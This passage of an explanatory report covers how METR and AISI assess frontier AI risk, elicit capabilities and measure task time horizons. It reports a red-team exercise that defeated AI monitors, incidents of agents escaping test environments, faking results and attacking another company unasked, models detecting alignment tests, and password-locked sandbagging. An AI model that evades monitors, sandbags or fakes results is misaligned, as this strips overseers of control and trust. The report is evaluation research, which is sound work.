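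A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI to test the company's defences. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes. The most advanced models have to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, and monitors can read it, so METR thought current models would find the same attack very hard.

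This assessment was much broader than the GPT-5 evaluation. In 2025, METR could base most of its case on what the model was unable to do. By spring 2026, it thought agents might be able to start a rogue deployment, so its case depended on how large and durable that deployment could become. The threat of rogue replication could now begin inside the developer's own systems, which also made it more like sabotage. METR still assesses the automation of AI research separately, and its *Updates* include reviews of Anthropic's work on that risk from May and November 2026.

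### The move towards propensity

Before the Frontier Risk Report came out, METR was already exploring ways to measure propensity, meaning how likely AI systems would be to take catastrophic actions in practice, according to its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February.

The main difficulty is that models often detect when they are being tested, and behave better when they do. METR has considered building very realistic simulations, but isn't sure that this is feasible, and its recent findings are discouraging. In a November 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor used AI agents to examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models were increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests from capability tests, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

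AISI is trying to make its simulations more convincing. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) describes an AISI test of whether models would sabotage research at an AI company. The model works inside Claude Code, a real programming tool, in a setup that presents it as a research agent at the company. A second model simulates the results of its commands, drawing on eight real research projects that AISI rewrote to look like the company's internal work. If a model behaves well in this test, that is reassuring only to the extent that it treated the simulation as real.

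METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks in the Frontier Risk Report. It relied more on incidents described in public documents, reported privately by companies or observed as cheating in its own tests. By the summer it had documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

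Incidents avoid some of the problems of artificial tests, but they can't show how common a behaviour is. Nobody knows how often agents had the chance to misbehave and didn't, and companies may miss some incidents or choose not to report them. METR wants independent researchers to investigate the worst cases, with permission to run the models involved and examine their training data. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR have already worked on one such investigation, an analysis of the Hugging Face attack, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit.

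### What the lists leave out

METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not cover misuse, chemical and biological weapons, persuasion or the effects of widespread use. These omissions follow from METR's purpose and probably also from its size. AISI has several times as many technical staff and can consult government specialists on weapons and crime. A favourable assessment from METR is therefore not evidence that a model would be safe if a terrorist used it.

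Some critics think that talk of AI escaping control directs attention to the wrong danger. One expert interviewed for Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* objects to the phrase "going rogue" for incidents in which people built agents to find security flaws and put them in poorly secured or permissive environments. In this expert's view, the phrase hides the human decisions that made the incidents possible, and the more immediate danger is people deliberately giving capable agents the means to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems, takes the incidents more seriously as evidence about the agents. He points out that agents from several developers repeatedly took routes their operators had not authorised.

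The Hugging Face attack gives some support to both views. OpenAI had given its models a hacking test. Nobody had asked them to attack another company, but Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that they did, using tens of thousands of automated actions. The incident is good evidence that companies can temporarily lose control of agents. It is much weaker evidence for the takeover scenario that first motivated METR's list, since the models were trying to raise their test score and did not appear to be seeking lasting power.

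AISI has faced the opposite complaint, that it neglects harms already happening. When the government launched the institute in 2023, it promised to examine risks ranging from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the complete loss of control over AI. When it renamed the institute in February 2025, it said AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although Peter Kyle said the institute's work would not change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, said he was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly cut bias from AISI's remit. He warned that a range of harms might go unaddressed and that it was unclear who else would deal with them.

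The criticism is stronger for bias than for misinformation. AISI still studies persuasion and the mass spread of AI-generated content, and its trends report covers people's use of AI to research political issues. But none of its six areas is about whether AI treats some groups unfairly, for example when an employer uses it to choose between job applicants.

There is a reasonable case for this division of labour. Bias often depends on how a particular employer or public service uses a model, so a regulator that can inspect that use may be better placed to find it than a body that tests models before release. AISI's specialists in weapons and hacking would also be hard to replace. But Birtwistle's objection still stands unless regulators have the money and technical skill to do the work, and moving bias out of AISI's remit did not provide either.

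## How do testers find the most a model can do?

A model may fail a dangerous task because the testers wrote a confusing prompt, left out a tool it needed or stopped it too early. Elicitation means removing such obstacles to get the model's best performance.

Poor elicitation does more damage in a dangerous-capability evaluation than on a leaderboard. Testers compare the evaluation score with a danger threshold, so a score that is too low can make a dangerous model look safe. On a leaderboard, if every model gets the same clumsy prompt, the scores may all be too low, but the ranking can still be roughly right.

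In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union, advises testers to mark every model's answers by the same rules. But it accepts that testers may need different prompts and settings to find out what each model can do.

### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

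Testers usually begin with the prompt, where they can tell the model to plan, split the task into parts or check its work. They then add tools such as a command line or internet access, and build a scaffold that keeps the model working. Small changes can matter. For example, some agents submit an answer without checking it despite having plenty of tokens left, so METR suggests a scaffold that shows the agent how many remain and reminds it to check.

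More elaborate scaffolds don't always help. METR (2024) tested agents on 195 fairly easy tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering science questions. GPT-4 scored 30% with a simple scaffold that let it run commands and Python code. METR then added more tools and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at every step. The score rose to 38%, but the difference could be due to chance. Two open-source scaffolds using the same model did noticeably worse than METR's simple one.

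In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's own coding tools did no better than its default scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, even though developers know their models best. In METR's earlier test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the Codex tool did much worse. The model's time horizon, here the time humans need for tasks that the model would complete half the time, was 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's scaffold and under an hour with Codex. This comparison was rough, because METR could not run both scaffolds on exactly the same tasks. METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for a different kind of work.

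### Attempts and feedback

A tester can spend a computing budget on one long attempt or divide it between several shorter ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study, compared the two approaches on public benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, dividing the budget between ten attempts raised the average success rate from 42% to 61%, with a question counted as solved if any attempt got it right. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the rate rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%. Short attempts at those problems often ended before the model had made enough progress. Newer models generally gained less from dividing the budget.

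McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit more than one answer within an attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised scores by 25 percentage points when the software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it didn't.

Whether such feedback is fair depends on the threat model. An attacker can run an exploit and see whether it works, so a hacking test can reasonably give the model the same information. Someone following a model's advice on growing a pathogen would find it much harder to check each step. Even when the model got no feedback, the study gave credit if any submission was right, which assumes that the user could recognise the right one. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

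### Fine-tuning and versions without refusals

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on selected examples. METR's 2024 guidelines asked testers to do at least enough of it for the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal. Further training can raise scores substantially. In METR's experiment with GPT-4, the raw model, which OpenAI had not yet trained to be an assistant, scored 5%, while the June 2023 release scored 30% with the same basic scaffold. That gain was about as large as the one from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the true gap may be smaller.

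Outside testers can rarely fine-tune a model as freely as its developer can. For this experiment, METR had to use OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which could train a model only on example answers. METR thought full access to the weights might give substantially stronger results.

Refusals are another obstacle, and developers can remove them more easily than outsiders can. AISI therefore asks developers for a helpful-only version. In 2026, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one. The name suggests that some of its safeguards were removed. OpenAI also let METR see the model's raw reasoning and provided a guide to setting up Codex.

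Testers without such a version can reword their requests or try jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get past a model's safeguards. The score then partly measures how good the testers are at jailbreaking. The International Network wants testers to state whether the safeguards were on and to record any jailbreaks and their effects.

Even a helpful-only version may wrongly report that it can't use the internet, do half of a task and suggest that someone else finish it, or stop with most of its budget unused. METR treats these as spurious failures too.

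METR also proposed a way to test elicitation methods. Researchers can train a "password-locked" model to perform badly unless it sees a password, then check whether the testers' methods recover its full ability without the password. This would help show whether elicitation can overcome sandbagging. But methods that work on an artificial lock might not work on a model that had learned to hide its abilities in some other way. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

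### Keeping development tasks apart from test tasks

Elicitation can also make a score too high. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 20 tasks, and the testers try ten prompts that are all equally good. If the results are independent, the average score is 50%, but the best of the ten will average about 67% through luck alone. Testers who report that best score would overstate the model's ability. They can make a similar mistake by adjusting a scaffold until it suits the particular tasks in the test.

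AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, is meant to prevent such mistakes and to make experiments by different teams comparable. It takes the form of a checklist:

- Before the main experiment, researchers choose a baseline to compare with, decide what type of analysis they will do and run a small pilot.
- They fix any glaring failures, check that the agent is using its tools properly and try all the prompting techniques that might help, such as asking the model to reason step by step.
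- They guard against data leakage, which happens when information about the test tasks gets into the development work.
- They record methods that failed as well as those that worked, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

The International Network refers testers to AISI's protocol, which divides the tasks into three groups. Testers use two to five tasks to explore how the model behaves, 70–80% to tune prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. They should not look at the final group while tuning. The Network calls using the same tasks for tuning and scoring one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

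These percentages are only a starting point, and they suit large sets of questions better than long agent tasks. A final score from 22 tasks is imprecise. Testers cannot divide a cyber range this way, because it is a simulated network in which the model attempts one long attack. They would need to develop their scaffold on other ranges or on smaller tasks.

METR's guidelines also separate development tasks from test tasks, but let testers repair spurious failures during the final test. Testers must count a failure if the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea, though they should already have tried to correct similar failures on the development tasks. METR also describes failures that are easy to fix for one task but not for all. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would help on that task but cause mistakes on others.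 Testers can either repair these failures in the final test or try to fix them beforehand and accept the ones that remain.

### How many tokens are enough?

Until late 2025, giving an agent more tokens rarely made much difference, because many models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that larger token budgets were starting to make more of a difference.

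AISI and the security company Irregular each ran some of their private hacking tasks on models released in November 2025 and earlier. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. Both used software that helps a model keep track of earlier work that no longer fits in the text it can read at once. Larger budgets helped older models, and helped newer ones more. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

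AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to a model's success rate. In its example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget grows 25-fold, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If the pattern continued, reaching 50% would take about 650 million tokens. Testers can therefore keep finding more ability for some time, but each similar gain takes about twice as many additional tokens as the last.

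Irregular proposed using "cost per success" to choose a budget. If ten attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, the cost per success is $50. The figure is high when the budget is very small because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is useful for estimating what an attack would cost, but a tester looking for the most a model can do may need a larger one.

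In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the argument from single scores to "capability curves", which show performance at every budget up to the limit. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the final score is only a lower bound.

A fixed token limit restricts agents most on long tasks. AISI compared 78 of its hacking tasks with 211 of METR's software tasks, using the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each one. A task that took a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens, although individual tasks varied a lot. A low limit therefore stops agents from finishing the tasks that would reveal the greatest ability.

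The token budget had a large effect on AISI's estimates. AISI estimated that the leading models would complete hacking tasks about 2 hours long 80% of the time with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and tasks about 14 hours long at the same success rate with 50 million. Progress over the previous year also looked about 60% steeper with the larger budget, which would make the doubling time more than a third shorter. AISI's earlier estimate of a doubling every 4.7 months used the smaller budget.

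The effect was much weaker in some other subjects. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with budgets far above the usual ones. The table shows how much the average score rose from the usual budget to the largest one they tried.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
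| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The usual budgets for the two software benchmarks were already large, which partly explains the small gains. On HealthBench, however, models stopped improving even though the usual budget was tiny. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems.

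METR's results on software tasks also suggest a limit to the gains from more tokens. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget at the time, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. MIRI, an AI safety nonprofit, reports in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that performance eventually levelled off for models from every release period in its data. These plateaus help testers judge when more tokens are unlikely to change the result. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", at which a model has stopped solving new tasks.

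### METR's margin for better elicitation

Even after thorough testing, someone may later find a better way to draw out a model's abilities, so METR's 2024 protocol included a margin. Testers would measure a model, raise the score to allow for later improvements, and compare the raised score with the danger threshold. The size of the margin would depend on the decision being made about the model. For example, a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights would have to allow for anyone fine-tuning it.

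METR used the GPT-4 experiment to estimate roughly how much further testers could improve an agent. Its own work on tools and scaffolds had added much less than OpenAI's training, so METR tentatively concluded that it was hard to improve an agent dramatically once its developer had trained it well. But METR had tried only some of the available techniques and expected substantial improvements were still possible.

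Later results justified that caution. The GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, so a margin based on them would not have allowed for gains from larger budgets. Two years later, AISI found that raising one model's budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased its 80% time horizon on hacking tasks from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

In November 2025 METR used a different kind of margin for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It projected how far OpenAI's models might improve over the next six months, using the high end of its estimates. The model had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, and the worst-case projection for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought that even a 20-hour time horizon would be too short for a model to replicate by itself or speed up AI research tenfold.

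This margin was much larger than one based on the 2024 experiment would have been, because it covered new models as well as better use of the existing one. It depended on there being no sudden breakthrough. It also depended on OpenAI having shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, which was another of the company's unverified assurances.

### Is the imagined attacker realistic?

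One objection is that a maximum score may be a poor guide to what an ordinary criminal could do, because few criminals have a team of evaluation specialists, a model without refusals and weeks to improve a scaffold. AISI partly accepts this, and uses elicitation experiments to represent attackers who differ in skill with models, knowledge of the subject and computing budget.

The objection is weak for computing power. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. METR's 2024 protocol recommended a computing budget of at least twice the cost of paying a person to do the task, which would be at least $800 for an eight-hour task at $50 an hour. Many criminals could afford AISI's budget, and falling token prices will make larger budgets affordable too.

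The objection is stronger when testers use model versions that don't refuse requests. Those results show what someone could do after stealing the weights or defeating the safeguards, and an ordinary customer may be unable to do either.

The main reply is that a model's abilities can improve after its release. Thousands of users will try different prompts and tools, and some will share what works. AISI cites research suggesting that elicitation techniques can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training. More directly, the study with Irregular found that even the older models did better with larger budgets and software for condensing their earlier work.

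METR's experience with scaffolds suggests that such gains are far from automatic. But a company can't recall published or stolen weights, so underestimating future improvements can be a permanent mistake. A maximum-effort test is a reasonable basis for that decision. To estimate what attackers can do now, testers also need results at lower levels of skill and spending.

### What testers should report

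*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would help the model solve more tasks. At a minimum, readers need to know the limits on tokens, turns, time and money, and whether performance was still rising when the model reached them. They also need to know how many attempts and submissions the model had, whether it received feedback, and whether a task counted as solved after one success.

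Testers should identify the version of the model, its scaffold and tools, and any safeguards that were active. The International Network also asks testers to name the company that ran the model, because the same model can perform differently on different services. It asks them to record the settings they tried and rejected, and how they divided the tasks between tuning and the final test. Testers can publish most of this without revealing the questions in secret tasks.

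METR's guidelines ask testers to explain failed runs, and to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that they believe their margin is large enough. Ideally, another team would then try to beat the score.

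## How does METR measure the length of tasks AI can complete?

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time. If a model has a 50% time horizon of one hour, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure because ordinary benchmarks saturate too quickly to track progress for long. GPT-2, from 2019, would score zero on a test hard enough for a current model. The time humans take to complete a task provides one scale for both. METR's blog post of the same title (2025) adds that agents often seemed to have the skills for each step of a job but to struggle with stringing many steps together, so the length of a job was a good guide to whether they would finish it.

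### Timing people

The original suite had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, METR's collection of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning problems, and 7 came from RE-Bench, a set of day-long research engineering problems. METR wrote the other 66, which take people less than a minute, so that it could measure early models.

| Human time | Example |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
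| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing financial trades about 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics chip |

To time the HCAST tasks, METR paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience. They worked in the same computer environment as the agents, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. It then took the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.

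RE-Bench problems have no natural finishing point, so METR assigned each one a length of eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked on it for seven to nine hours. METR had no times from successful human attempts at 21 HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated how long those tasks would take a person.

Like the AI agents, the people METR timed were new to each task. In a small experiment on problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project might finish it in a few minutes.

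### Fitting the curve

Each agent attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then plots the agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time. On a logarithmic scale, the step from one minute to two is as large as the step from one hour to two. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in the models' average success rate from task to task.

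For each model, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. The formula is easier to follow in terms of odds, meaning the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the odds of success are 1 to 1, which is a 50% chance. If β is 1, doubling the length of the task halves the odds.

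METR chooses the h and β that make the model's actual passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to tasks that resemble each other. Each task in a family of n similar tasks counts as 1/√n of a task, so four crossword-making tasks count as two in total.

To find the horizon for any other success rate p, set the odds equal to p/(1 − p) and solve for t:

(h / t)^β = p / (1 − p)

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

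Suppose two models each have a 50% horizon of 4 hours, but β is 1 for the first and 0.6 for the second. For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 0.25. The first model's 80% horizon is therefore 4 × 0.25, or 1 hour, and the second's is 4 × 0.25^(1/0.6), or about 24 minutes. The table shows each model's chance of success on tasks of different lengths.

| Human time for the task | β = 1 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
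| 30 minutes | 89% | 78% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 70% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 30% |

Although both models have the same headline figure, the one with the flatter curve is less reliable on short tasks and more likely to complete a very long one.

Both slopes are realistic. In the original paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies a β of about 1. A year later, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which implies a β of about 0.6. Between the two models, the 50% horizon grew about twelvefold and the 80% horizon less than fivefold. METR changed some of the tasks between the two measurements, and part of the flattening may come from the way METR fits the curve.

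A company that wants to hand over work without checking it might care more about a 99% horizon. The formula gives about 2.4 minutes for one of the two imaginary models and 7 seconds for the other. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a single faulty task could change the result a lot.

METR calculates its confidence intervals by resampling its data. It randomly draws task families, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then fits the curve again and repeats the whole process thousands of times. The interval is wide if a model's horizon changes greatly depending on which tasks are drawn.

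### What the number does not mean

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans, though people often mistake it for the length of time an agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Running for three days without solving a task that takes a person one hour would add nothing to an agent's horizon.

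METR counts a task as long only if it can't be split into separate short ones. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. METR wants tasks such as debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem and a person has to remember what they have already tried.

A model with a two-hour horizon can consistently pass some two-hour tasks and consistently fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that included its estimated horizon at the time. The model always passed about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

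### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 leading models released between 2019 and early 2025. The 50% horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate.

METR's researchers trusted this trend more than the horizon of any single model. If their eight-hour tasks happened to be unusually easy for AI, they would overestimate every model's horizon, but the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's would change much less. Progress may also have sped up in 2024. Among models from that year, the horizon doubled about every three months, but there were too few models to support a forecast.

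By the end of the year the best models were passing most of the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks rated at eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation software.

The additions narrowed the confidence intervals. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had successfully timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the other 26.

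The new tasks also changed the trend. Estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
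| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Every row except the last shows METR's January 2026 figures. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made recent models' curves too flat and inflated their horizons. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20%, and the figure for Opus 4.6 includes this correction.

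The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because the suite had few tasks the model could not do. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she did not take the 12 hours literally. In January she had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by March she thought this was much too low. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

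METR published a new version of its time-horizon measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. It also added more open-ended tasks that require judgement, on which models did worse than people. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

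At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original seven months. This comparison exaggerates the recent acceleration because the seven-month trend goes back to 2019. Version 1.1 had already given a doubling time of about 4.3 months for models released since 2023 and 2.9 months for those released since 2024. The November figure lies between these two, so it looks more like a continuation of the recent trend than further acceleration.

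### Are the tasks like real work?

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a program to check the result, which many real jobs lack. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals, limited resources or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

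Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidy tasks of the same length. Each point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. But models improved just as fast on the messier half of the tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates in both halves rose by about 40 points over the period studied. This is reasonable evidence that messiness lowers the horizon without slowing its growth, at least up to a messiness score of 8. The suite contained no work as messy as a research paper, so these results provide little evidence about such work.

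METR's tasks also cover a narrow range of subjects, mostly computing. In follow-up work, METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons. It expects a single model's horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A model with a one-week horizon on METR's suite could therefore have a horizon of minutes in some other job.

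Another problem with automatic checking is that code can pass its tests and still be poor. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), software maintainers rejected half of the AI solutions that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports. Their reasons included poor code quality and failure to follow the project's conventions.

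This could make a large difference to the horizon. If maintainers rejected half of the passing solutions at every task length, a model that passed every test would produce acceptable work only half the time, and a less than perfect model would have no 50% horizon. That is probably too harsh, since a programmer can often repair a rejected solution quickly, and a model might do so after reading the maintainer's comments. METR agrees that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

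*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal research work. Naam estimated METR's 80% horizon for recent models by converting their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For the same models, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September 2026, the conversion gave 26.7 hours. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies that OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes.

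Part of this gap probably comes from the conversion. METR's 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 was about 70 minutes in February. If horizons had doubled every 3.6 months from then on, they would have reached roughly four and a half hours by September, which is far short of 26.7 hours but still more than 20 times OpenAI's figure.

Some of the remaining difference may come from whose time the companies counted. If they counted the time of their own researchers, who know the project well, the same task would seem much shorter than if they had timed one of METR's contractors. The factor of 5 to 18 that METR found on its own code would then explain much of the difference, though it came from only a few tasks. Naam also considers that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. Even so, the comparison is a strong reason not to treat METR's horizon as the amount of ordinary work an employer could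 hand over, and METR gives the same warning.

### How reliable are the numbers?

The human times are noisy even when METR measured them instead of estimating them. In a March 2026 analysis, METR found that about 80% of individual measured times were within a factor of three of a task's true length, as estimated from several people's attempts, while about 80% of its researchers' estimates were within a factor of four.

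These errors make the best models' 50% horizons too long, because the tasks with the longest ratings are more likely to be ones that METR has overestimated. METR tried to correct for this by adding noise to the data, measuring the effect and projecting backwards to a case with no noise. This lowered the horizon for Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR considers the correction very uncertain. A simpler method, rating every task longer than eight hours at exactly eight, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10–15%.

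There is also an error in the opposite direction, because METR left failed human attempts out of its averages. About half of the attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks failed. If one person finishes in three hours and another gives up after six, counting only the three hours makes the task look easier than it is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

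In the same analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% regardless of how the blogger treated the human times. The blogger did not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and the true trend could be different.

The choice of curve also affects the estimates. On a logistic curve, a model almost never fails very easy tasks, but real models sometimes do. A few such failures flatten the whole curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. To show the effect, METR changed the results for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

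METR tried about a dozen alternative methods. The one that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting used the same steepness for every model, and it gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of a little over eight hours. Across all reasonable methods, estimates for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Earlier models were further from the limits of the task suite, and the choice of method generally affected their estimates less.

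A handful of tasks can affect the estimated horizon as much as the curve does. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR removed those tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the ones responsible for the drop. Those were mostly RE-Bench problems about optimising a program or model, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at.

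METR responds to most of these criticisms by pointing out that the alternative estimates usually stay within its published confidence intervals. But those intervals are very wide, and most of the changes METR tried would lower the recent 50% horizons. The central estimates for the best models in early 2026 were therefore more likely too high than too low, unless the failed human attempts matter as much as ErnestScribbler's analysis suggests.

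A more basic assumption is that tasks become harder for AI at a steady rate as they take people longer. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by fitting a flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, difficulty for AI barely increased. Outside that range, it rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may account for some of the rapid growth on METR's chart between early GPT-4 and the models of 2025, but it cannot explain growth from 5 hours to a week.

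### Why use it to assess danger?

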